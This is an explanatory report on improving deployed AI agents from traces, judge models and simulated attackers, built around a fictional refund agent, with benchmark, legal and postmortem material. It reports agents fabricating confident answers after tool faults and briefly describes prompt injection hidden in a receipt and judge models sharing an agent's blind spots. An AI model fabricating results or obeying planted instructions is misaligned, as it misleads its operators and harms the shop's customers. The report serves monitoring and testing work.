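# Improving deployed AI agents from error logs and simulated adversarial testing

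## Deployed agents, their errors and the improvement loop

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as search, databases, email or a browser. The model reads a request, calls a tool, reads the output and chooses its next action, continuing until it delivers a result or stops. Companies already run agents that prepare insurance approvals for clinicians, help sales staff with customer care and sort through software incidents. In use, these agents make errors that earlier tests did not catch. An agent's operator, the organisation that runs it, therefore records what the agent did, works out why some runs went wrong, changes the agent, and tests the new version on simulated users and attackers before deploying it.

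The running example is a fictional online shop whose refund agent handles 10,000 conversations a day. The agent looks up the order, reads the shop's rules on returns, and either refunds the customer or declines. In 0.5% of conversations, or 50 a day, it grants a refund that the rules forbid. A developer who tries out 100 typical conversations before launch has about a 61% chance of seeing no wrongful refunds (0.995 to the power of 100). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she needs about 600 conversations, which the live agent handles in under an hour and a half.

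### The parts of an agent

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. Nearly everything an operator can edit belongs to the harness. The prompt is the standing text that the model reads before each conversation. A policy is a written rule the agent must obey, such as "no refund more than 30 days after delivery". A procedure fixes the order of steps for a kind of task, such as looking up the delivery date before promising a refund. Policies and procedures usually sit in the prompt, but the operator can also build them into a tool, so that the refund function rejects a late claim. The operator can also change the tools' code, permissions and descriptions. Memory carries over information from earlier steps or conversations,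 and routing determines which model, sub-agent or human gets each request. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are outside the harness, and an operator can change them only by training the model further.

In practice, operators mostly improve agents by editing text. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights, partly because a tuned model needs costly retraining whenever the provider releases a new version. In the survey, 79% wrote their prompts by hand, with or without a language model's help, and 9% used an automatic prompt optimiser. About 59% combined several models. Cost was one reason, but some teams kept an old model running because its replacement broke existing prompts and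 workflows. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. The data come from April to November 2025 and over-represent the researchers' own networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates for the industry.

### How an agent's errors differ from software faults

Ordinary programs also have intermittent and silent faults, so agents differ in this respect only in degree. The difference is still large enough to change how an operator has to work.

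The same input can produce different runs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and found that two undisturbed runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not help much. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 runs of coding agents, reports that results still varied at temperature zero, and varied more for one configuration. According to *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), providers' servers add to the variation because they batch requests, round numbers and spread the load over machines. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), identical reruns of a clinical agent on the same case sometimes ordered a different medication or dose.

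Many failures nevertheless repeat. In the data-processing study, one model got the same verdict on all three runs for 93% of tasks, and it failed 28 of those tasks every time. An operator thus faces both failures that occur on every run and intermittent ones, and the intermittent ones make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If the refund agent errs on a certain order in one run out of three, it has a two-in-three chance of passing a single retest without any repair.

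Errors also surface late. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find the earliest fault that contributed to each final failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. These figures come from one model's annotations. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, the model placed the origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive, though the two definitions differ, so the labels need not match. In one case from *Failure as a Process* (2026), a coding agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a website in the wrong directory until another command returned an error at step 23.

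A deployed agent's mistakes accumulate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, the chance of a wrong step is 40.4% right after a wrong step and 3.0% right after a correct one. Presumably, part of that gap exists because agents err more often on hard tasks, so it overstates how much one mistake causes the next.

The third difference is that an agent can fail without raising an error. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to run agents. A patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, so a conventional log monitor would detect nothing wrong. Agents often miss such faults too. Kraishan planted faults in the tools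 and counted how often the agent treated the result as a problem. It did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error and in 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value. The second rate is only 32 points above the 26.8% of trials in which agents reported a problem when Kraishan had planted none. A line in the prompt asking the agent to check each result made no difference. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident answer that the agent had made up.

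In 72% of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An operator who reads the record afterwards can still find that evidence.

### Accidental and provoked errors

The refund agent makes an accidental error when it misreads a date or overlooks a rule, and the customer may never know. An error is provoked when someone deliberately tries to get a forbidden outcome. A customer may falsely claim that the parcel never arrived, or that a manager has already approved the refund. Others use prompt injection, hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as an attached receipt, to divert it from its user's task. As Wang, Pei and colleagues point out, a security breach therefore need not start with a malfunction inside the agent, and permissions wider than the job requires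 make the damage worse.

The two kinds of error need separate measurement and often different repairs. The refund agent's 0.5% applies to ordinary traffic. An agent that almost never errs with honest customers can still fail nearly every time against one particular trick, and an attacker who finds that trick will repeat it and may tell others. Adding a reminder of the 30-day limit to the prompt may fix a misreading, but a persistent liar can try to argue with the reminder. He will have more trouble with a refund tool that checks the delivery record itself. The two kinds of error look much alike in the log because both end in a successful call to the refund tool.

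Operators have given provoked errors less attention. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put correctness before security and relied on restrictions such as read-only access. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests concerned security, performance, privacy or similar requirements, though most of those tests dealt with security.

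### The loop

Wang, Pei and colleagues divide the running of agents into monitoring, detection of anomalies, location of the root cause, and resolution. An operator who wants to change the agent for good, and not just rescue one run, has to add a check of the repair, a test against adversaries and a controlled release. For the refund agent the whole sequence looks like this:

| Stage | What the operator does | What the next stage receives |
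|---|---|---|
| Record | Stores the trace of each run: inputs, model outputs, tool calls, tool results, final state | 10,000 traces a day |
| Detect | Flags suspect runs by fixed rules, complaints or a judge model (a language model that grades traces) | Flagged traces, some of them false alarms |
| Diagnose | Decides which step, component or instruction caused the failure | A suspected cause: for split orders, the agent counts the 30 days from the last parcel |
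| Change | Edits the prompt, a policy, a procedure, a tool or the model | A candidate version |
| Check | Reruns the failed cases and a set of cases that the old version got right | A candidate that cures the fault, and a list of regressions (cases right before the change and wrong after it) |
| Test against adversaries | Sets simulated attackers on the candidate in a sandbox, a test environment that should have no contact with real people, money or systems | The share of attacks that succeed, with their traces |
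| Release | Gives the candidate a small part of live traffic, then the rest | Live runs that carry the new version's number |
| Record again | Stores the new traces | Evidence on whether 50 wrongful refunds a day have become fewer |

A candidate that fails its check goes back to diagnosis, as does any successful attack, which is treated as a new failure. A mistake at one stage also affects the stages after it. If detection misses a wrongful refund, the refund is never diagnosed, and a wrong diagnosis leads to an edit that doesn't fix the problem.

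In *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, a page of guidance for its cloud customers, AWS advises operators to collect feedback on single actions, whole tasks and whole sessions. Feedback at one level is not enough. When the refund agent grants a wrongful refund, the tool call succeeds and the customer leaves happy, so only an evaluation of the task itself reveals the error. AWS also warns against agents that modify themselves while running, because feedback is noisy and a bad automatic update reaches every running copy. The page offers no measurements for this and recommends AWS's own products, but the reasoning is sound enough.

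A small experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues gives some idea of what the early stages contribute, although it only covers repair within a single run. They planted mistakes in 72 of 96 short workflows, including refunds where the agent updated the wrong order and left a permanent entry in an audit record. Repair after the run left the final state correct in 99% of cases, but only 50% of runs were free of unsafe operations, the same as with no repair, because the audit entries stayed. When a detector interrupted the agent midway, that figure rose to 87.5%. Telling the agent which step caused the fault rescued two more runs, too few to distinguish from chance. The detector caught all 72 faults without a false alarm, but these were planted faults in small workflows, so the result is limited evidence of how it would perform on live traffic.

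### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Many studies of the later stages use two public benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). The first, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), covers customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). The agent receives a policy document and tools that read and write a database it cannot otherwise see. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper ones. If the rules permit only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to be told both amounts.

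The wording of the conversation may vary from run to run, but each task permits only one correct end state. The score is

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information (here the two sums of money). Otherwise each is 0. The rule is quick and objective, and it has a gap that Yao and colleagues acknowledge: an agent that returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy and still scores 1.

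Because runs vary, τ-bench also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(c,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of c. The benchmark averages this estimate over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21%. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all of eight attempts. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, eight successes in a row would have happened only 2% of the time, so the failures must have clustered in particular tasks. Current models score far higher.

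Yao and colleagues read through 40 failed retail runs and traced four to mistakes in the customer's instructions, so a failed test is not always the agent's fault. When they deleted the policy document from the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where common sense mostly agreed with the rules. An operator may therefore be editing a policy that has little effect on what the agent does.

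*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the agent must talk a simulated customer through repairs on her own phone. The customer has tools as well, whereas in τ-bench she can only talk. A program assembles the tasks from small parts, each with a function that creates a fault (airplane mode on), one that solves it, and one that tests the final state (service connected). The program generates 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. Success rates for two models fell by 18 and 25 points when the models had to guide a customer instead of operating everything themselves. This comparison separates failures of communication from failures of reasoning.

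The simulated customers also make errors. Barres and colleagues had people read the transcripts and found customer errors in 16% of telecom conversations, 40% of retail ones and 47% of airline ones, though most did not prevent the agent from finishing the task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 real people play the customer and found that simulated customers were more cooperative and that agents succeeded more often with them. A shop that measures 0.5% wrongful refunds with simulated customers should expect a different rate with real ones, quite possibly a worse one.

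## Recording what an agent does and spotting failures

To find out why the refund agent granted a forbidden refund, the shop needs the trace of that conversation. Huo and colleagues say each step of a trace should include the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the concrete action, and what the environment returned. The shop also needs facts about the whole run, such as the prompt version and what the order database contained afterwards. In the fictional trace below, from 14 May, a customer wants to return a kettle. The shop's policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery.

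| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:07 | Start | Conversation 88213; agent version 2.4, prompt 31, returns policy 12, refund tool 5; name of the model |
| 10:02:08 | Input | The customer asks for her money back on the kettle from order 4471 |
| 10:02:10 | Tool call | Look up order 4471 |
| 10:02:11 | Tool result | Kettle, £40, delivered 3 April; toaster, £35, delivered 22 April |
| 10:02:14 | Model output | Notes that the order arrived on 22 April, within 30 days, and chooses to refund |
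| 10:02:14 | Tool call | Refund £40 for the kettle in order 4471 |
| 10:02:15 | Tool result | Success |
| 10:02:17 | Model output | Tells the customer that her money is on its way |
| 10:02:18 | Final state | Database lists the kettle as refunded, £40 |

The kettle had arrived 41 days earlier, so the refund was against policy. The agent counted from the toaster's delivery, only 22 days earlier. The run took 11 seconds and produced no error, so this is a silent failure, like the scheduling agent's premature cancellation.

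Each part of the trace rules out a different explanation. Without the result of the order lookup, the shop could see that it had refunded a 41-day-old kettle, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had misread two dates or the order system had returned only one. The shop would need to clarify its policy to fix the first fault and repair the tool to fix the second. Without the customer's message, the shop couldn't rule out that she had provoked the error by lying about the delivery date. The arguments of the refund call show which item and amount the agent requested, so the shop can check whether the refund tool did something else.

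Version numbers help the shop compare cases. If a colleague rewrote the returns policy on 12 May and the traces record the policy's version, the shop can count wrongful refunds before and after the change. It can also rerun the kettle case on the exact version of the agent that failed. Timestamps show the order of events. If the warehouse corrected the kettle's delivery date at 10:05, the agent could not have known the right date at 10:02. The shop has to take the final state from the database, because an agent can promise a refund and never issue it. The model's reasoning can help the shop find a suspect step, but it is not always a reliable account of why the model acted.

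### A common format for traces

Many software teams record what their programs do with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a shared format for such records. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation and its start and end times. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list the fields a span should have for a call to a language model or a tool. For a model call, they include the provider, the model requested, the model that produced the response, the temperature, the number of input and output tokens (word fragments), and the reason the model stopped. For a tool call, they include the tool's name and an identifier for the call. A companion page, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the agent's name and version and an identifier that links all the spans of one conversation.

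An operator who fills in all these fields still lacks part of the kettle trace. The fields for model calls and tool calls don't include version numbers for individual prompts or tools, so the shop must either add them or make sure that agent version 2.4 always refers to the same set of prompts and tools. It must also save the final state of its database separately.

The format is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One release renamed the field for the provider, and the next added an event for evaluation results, so an operator can store a judge model's verdict in the same format as the run. The conventions now have their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*), where Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the vendor TrueFoundry, found no official release as of 21 August 2026. Older recording software is supposed to keep using the old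 field names until its user opts in to the new ones, so two parts of the same agent may label the same thing differently. A search for failures that uses only one of the names will miss the traces recorded under the other, without any warning.

### Full logs and privacy

OpenTelemetry makes the most useful fields optional and leaves them off by default. These are the prompt, the customer's messages, the model's replies, the tool arguments and the tool results, which it warns may contain personal or other sensitive information. With the default settings, the trace of the kettle refund would consist of a few model calls and two tool calls with their names, timings and token counts, and no errors, whether or not the refund was correct.

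OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the content. The default is to record none of it. An operator can instead store the text directly in the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best suited to systems, such as test systems, that have manageable volumes and whose storage meets any applicable privacy rules. For live systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the span. Engineers who watch for slow responses can then work with the spans, while a smaller group has access to what customers wrote.

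The recording software can also pass text through a function supplied by the operator, which can edit the text before it is stored. The shop could use this to replace names and card numbers with placeholders, but it should consider each field separately. The investigation doesn't need the customer's name, but a filter that blanks out all dates would remove the only evidence of what went wrong with the kettle. Using the same placeholder for a customer every time is better than leaving a blank, because the shop can then see that one unnamed customer has claimed five lost parcels this month.

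### Legal duties in the EU

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and education, to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the system's provider and by the deployer, who uses it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it does not specify whether logs must contain prompts, tool results or version numbers.

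The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they identify a serious incident, immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

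These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in its Official Journal on 24 July. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, names automatic logging among the postponed duties and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, but data protection law still covers its logs because they contain customers' names and purchases.

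### Signals of failure

With 10,000 traces a day, the shop needs a way to choose which ones to examine closely. The cheapest way is a fixed rule that compares the final state with the policy. Every night, a program can list all refunds, look up when each item arrived, and flag any refund made more than 30 days after delivery. This would catch the kettle refund. The program has to take the delivery date from the warehouse's data, because the agent's reasoning had the wrong date for the kettle.

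A rule of this kind covers all the traffic and makes few mistakes, but somebody has to think of it first, and many policies are hard to write as rules. "Refund late returns if the customer had a good reason" is one example, because no database column records whether the reason was good. Operators also neglect the rules they could write. Huo and colleagues observe that developers look at traces in monitoring products while debugging but rarely turn what they find into reusable automated tests.

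Complaints cost nothing to collect and can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, but they are one-sided. A customer will complain if the agent refuses her valid claim, but not if it gives her £40 she wasn't entitled to. If the shop tuned its agent on complaints alone, it would see only the wrongful refusals and make the agent more and more generous.

Retries can signal failures that customers don't report. If a customer asks the same question three times, or returns the next day about the same order, the first answer probably failed her. An agent that calls the same tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments is often stuck. Both patterns are easy to count in a trace that includes conversation and order numbers. A customer may also retry because she disliked a correct refusal, so confirming a failure requires reading the trace.

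The operator can also run the same case several times and check whether the results differ, using stand-in tools so that no real refunds are issued. If the agent has a one-in-three chance of wrongly refunding a certain order on each run, three runs will disagree two-thirds of the time (1 − 8/27 − 1/27). The operator doesn't need to know the right answer to use this method. However, it misses errors that the agent makes every time, and the misreading of split orders may well be one of them. It also raises false alarms where several outcomes are acceptable, and it triples the computation for each case.

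### How many traces to read

For errors that no rule covers, someone has to read traces. At the shop's rate of 0.5%, the chance that n randomly chosen traces contain at least one wrongful refund is

1 − 0.995^n.

A sample of 200 traces has a 63% chance of including at least one wrongful refund, and a sample of 598 has a 95% chance. If one fault, such as misreading split orders, causes a tenth of the wrongful refunds, a reviewer who never overlooks an error must read about 6,000 traces for a 95% chance of seeing that fault at least once.

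If the reviewer reads 200 traces and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 wrongful refunds a day. At that rate, about one in twenty samples of 200 traces would contain no errors. Measuring the rate takes far more reading than finding a first example. To estimate an error rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, the shop would have to review about 19,000 traces, nearly two days of traffic.

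Random sampling wastes most of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer can often avoid this by sampling only conversations where the error could occur. Suppose that 2,000 of the day's 10,000 conversations end in a refund. All 50 wrongful refunds are among them, so the error rate in that group is 2.5%, and reviewing 119 traces gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. To get the rate for all traffic, the shop multiplies the group's rate by 0.2, the group's share of all conversations. It needs a separate sample of refusals to find customers whom the agent wrongly turned away.

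Adobe uses a more elaborate method for the AI Assistant in its Experience Platform. Its staff first tried to label nearly every question, but gave up when customers were asking thousands a month. Now a program converts each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. An algorithm then picks a small set of examples, called a coreset, whose weighted average embedding is as close as possible to the average for all the traffic. Adobe reports that a coreset estimates the error rate more accurately than a random sample of the same size.

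The method assumes, as Adobe states, that the error rate is a linear function of the embedding. This requires errors to be more common in some regions of the map than in others, as they would be if the assistant made more mistakes with one product. Adobe also says that its coresets preserve rare but serious cases, but they may miss ones like the kettle conversation. That conversation reads like hundreds of correct refunds and would sit among them on the map, so an algorithm that looks for unusual text would not single it out. For failures like this, sorting conversations by what the agent did (refunded a split order) is likely to work better than sorting them by what people wrote.

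### Judge models

A judge model can read every trace. The shop gives it the returns policy and the trace and asks whether the agent followed the policy. Huo and colleagues note that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. At that length, 10,000 traces a day would come to a billion tokens, which would cost $1,000 at $1 per million. Refund conversations are much shorter, so they would cost less to read.

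Two numbers describe how well a judge works. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct runs that it leaves alone. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity sounds good. On one day of the shop's traffic, it would produce these results:

| | Wrongful refund | No wrongful refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
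| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

More than four out of five flags are false alarms. The judge wrongly flags only 2% of correct runs, but there are 199 times as many correct runs as errors. The flags are still useful because a reviewer who reads all 244 flagged traces finds 45 wrongful refunds, while 244 random traces would contain one or two.

A dashboard that displayed the share of flagged conversations as the error rate would report 2.4%, almost five times the truth. The operator can correct for this. If p is the true error rate, the judge flags a share

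f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

of all conversations. The first term counts the errors it catches and the second the false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the shop, this is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88, or 0.5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

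The correction is unreliable when errors are rare, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. With 244 flags, the formula gives a true error rate of 1.1% if the judge's specificity is 98.5%, but a negative rate if it is 97.5%. To estimate the specificity to within half a percentage point, the shop must have people label about 3,000 correct conversations. If it draws them at random from live traffic, those labels already give a direct estimate of the error rate, about 0.5% plus or minus a quarter of a point. The specificity may also change whenever the traffic, the policy or the judge model changes, and then the shop has to measure it again.

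Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, the daily number of flags would vary by chance by about 30 in either direction, which would move the corrected rate between roughly 0.2% and 0.8%. If a repair halved the wrongful refunds from 50 a day to 25, the expected number of flags would fall from 244 to 222, a drop that could easily happen by chance. To tell whether the repair worked, the shop would need to compare weeks, or have people check flagged traces from before and after the repair.

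Operators who validate a judge usually ask how often it agrees with people, and for rare errors a plain percentage is close to meaningless. The judge in the table agrees with a perfect human reviewer on 98.0% of conversations. A program that never flags anything would agree on 99.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, handles this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

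Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each flagged conversations at random at their usual rate. Here it is 97.1%. The judge's kappa is 0.30, and the program that never flags has a kappa of 0. Sensitivity and specificity, reported separately, give the operator more information than either figure.

A published figure for a different judge and task is a poor substitute for this measurement, and so is a small trial. For instance, Wang, Pei and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms, but only 24 of the workflows it was tested on had no planted fault. A detector with a false-alarm rate of nearly 12% would have a one-in-twenty chance of raising no alarms on 24 such workflows, and it would raise more than 1,100 false alarms a day at the shop.

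Average sensitivity can also hide a type of failure that the judge consistently misses. The five wrongful refunds it misses may not be a random selection. If the policy is vague about split orders, a judge that reads the same policy may make the same mistake as the agent and approve every wrongful refund on those orders. For the same reason, adding a second judge helps less than expected. The shop can reduce the problem by giving the judge information the agent lacked, such as the warehouse's delivery date for the item, and by having people read a random sample of traces that the judge did not flag.

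### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company eventually found three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model, and that its tests had missed the problems users were reporting.

The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load over its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

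The second came from a faulty configuration on 25 August. It occasionally made the model produce out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The third was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had worked around a fault that sometimes dropped the most probable next token. In late August, engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper compiler bug. Its symptoms changed with unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

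Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, in which a small group gets a new version first. It gives several reasons why these did not help, including that the evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could still pass. Rare errors also have little effect on an average score. Suppose a test of 500 tasks, with a usual pass rate of 80%, had run on the affected servers, and a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to pass. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score would have dropped by 0.16 points, while chance alone moves such a score by almost two points from one test to the next.

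Users could notice the problem more easily because the damage was uneven. Once the wrong server had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle that user's next ones too, so a few people got repeated bad answers while most saw nothing wrong. An average over all requests hides this pattern, but a breakdown by user or server would have shown it. An operator that had built an agent on Sonnet 4 would probably have learned little from its own traces, because the model's name was correct throughout.

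Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, weeks after the first complaints, which it says were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the company had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected the load change made that day. Privacy controls slowed the work further. They limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those users have not reported, so the engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug.

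The postmortem is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders cannot check its percentages, but the company had little reason to invent failures in its own tests. Anthropic promised evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably, and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It added a test for out-of-place characters to its release process. It also planned tools for investigating user feedback while protecting privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

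## Finding the cause of a failure in the log

A reviewer can spot the misread date in the kettle trace within a minute, but most of the failed runs that researchers study are much longer. Even at three minutes each, the shop's 244 flagged traces would take twelve hours a day to review. Researchers are therefore trying to automate failure attribution, which is identifying the step, component or instruction that caused a failed run. They mostly study multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different prompts and tools share a task. Often one agent, the orchestrator, makes the plan and instructs the others. Much of this work also applies to a single agent like the shop's.

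### Types of failure

Before looking for the cause of one failure, an operator can sort many failures into types and count them. MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, is the usual point of comparison. Six experts annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They compared their labels, revised the list of types over several rounds, and ended with 14 failure modes in three categories. Specification issues include disobeying instructions, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. Inter-agent misalignment includes ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. Task verification failures include stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

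The annotators reached a high Cohen's kappa of 0.88, but they had revised the definitions together. This agreement shows that trained people can apply the labels consistently, but it does not show whether the labeled behavior caused the failure. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents, step repetition was common in both successful and failed runs (71% against 59% for one model). Some repetition is probably a normal part of exploring a problem.

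The labels also depend on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep a private context, and three MAST modes (lost history, conversation resets and step repetition) have no counterpart there. It also adds modes, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the capability it needs.

An operator can draw up a list of failure types without reading thousands of failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 11 categories and 26 finer labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the categories and about 81% of the labels. Samples of 500 contained 95% of the labels, and even samples of 2,000 sometimes lacked one. One of the rarest labels was a misread tool output, the error in the kettle case. That error may be far more common at the shop, but the operator can't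 assume that a sample of 50 failures will include it.

### The responsible agent and the decisive step

A label like "disobeyed the specification" fits the kettle refund and gives the shop little help in preventing the next one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined a more specific task: given the log of a failed run, name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with agent i's action at step t replaced by a correct one. The error is decisive if

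Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In the kettle trace, the earliest is the note at 10:02:14 that the order arrived on 22 April. Huo and colleagues also ask at which step a failure became inevitable, which can be later. In this trace, the agent could still have corrected itself until it called the refund tool.

Taken literally, the definition makes almost any mistake decisive as long as the run was still recoverable, because the actions after step t are also corrected in τ′, and a run in which everything afterwards goes right will normally succeed. The rule would then select the first mistake, however trivial. Zhang and colleagues' annotators instead looked for the most severe mistake, which may be at a different step.

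Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems on web research and general assistant tasks. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of them and settled those by discussion. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of giving the log to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The accuracies below are averages over short runs from automatically generated teams and long runs from a hand-built system, both with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task. The token counts are for the hand-built system.

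| Method | What the model does | Right agent | Right step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | Reads the whole log and names the agent and step | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Binary search | Chooses the half of the log with the error, then halves that, down to one step | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Step-by-step | Goes through the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
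| Random guess | | 20.6% | 11.6% | none |

The best method found the decisive step barely more often than guessing. On logs of 93 steps or more, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero. But all-at-once came within five steps of the right one in 43% of the long runs, and when Zhang and colleagues counted verdicts across all the long runs, every method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. An operator could use such counts to decide which agent to examine first, but not to explain a particular failure.

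These results are now out of date, and they were low partly because of the prompt. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) added step numbers to the log and included a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines. With the correct answer supplied, GPT-4o's all-at-once accuracy on the long runs rose from 6% to 24%.

TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, requires finding every error in a trace, not just the decisive one. *DCFA* (2026) argues for the narrower task because, it claims, the decisive error is the most useful one to repair. That is true for rescuing a single run, but an operator who is permanently changing the agent also needs to know about errors that happened to do no harm this time.

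### Causes that lie upstream

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank customer who wants to deposit a $25 check and then close her account. The agent leaves the amount out of the deposit call, so the deposit fails, and the account can't be closed while the deposit is missing. The agent repeats the faulty call. When it tries to repair its own run, it blames the account information.

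This run was one of 83 that failed on the banking tasks of τ-bench. Zhao and colleagues compared each run with the benchmark's list of required actions and took the earliest violation as the root cause. In 78 runs, the agent had made a wrong tool call or omitted a required one, and in the other five it had only communicated badly. The root cause came before the final failure in 62 of the 78. The median distance between the two was 4 required steps, and the maximum was 26. On average, 3.2 more violations followed the first.

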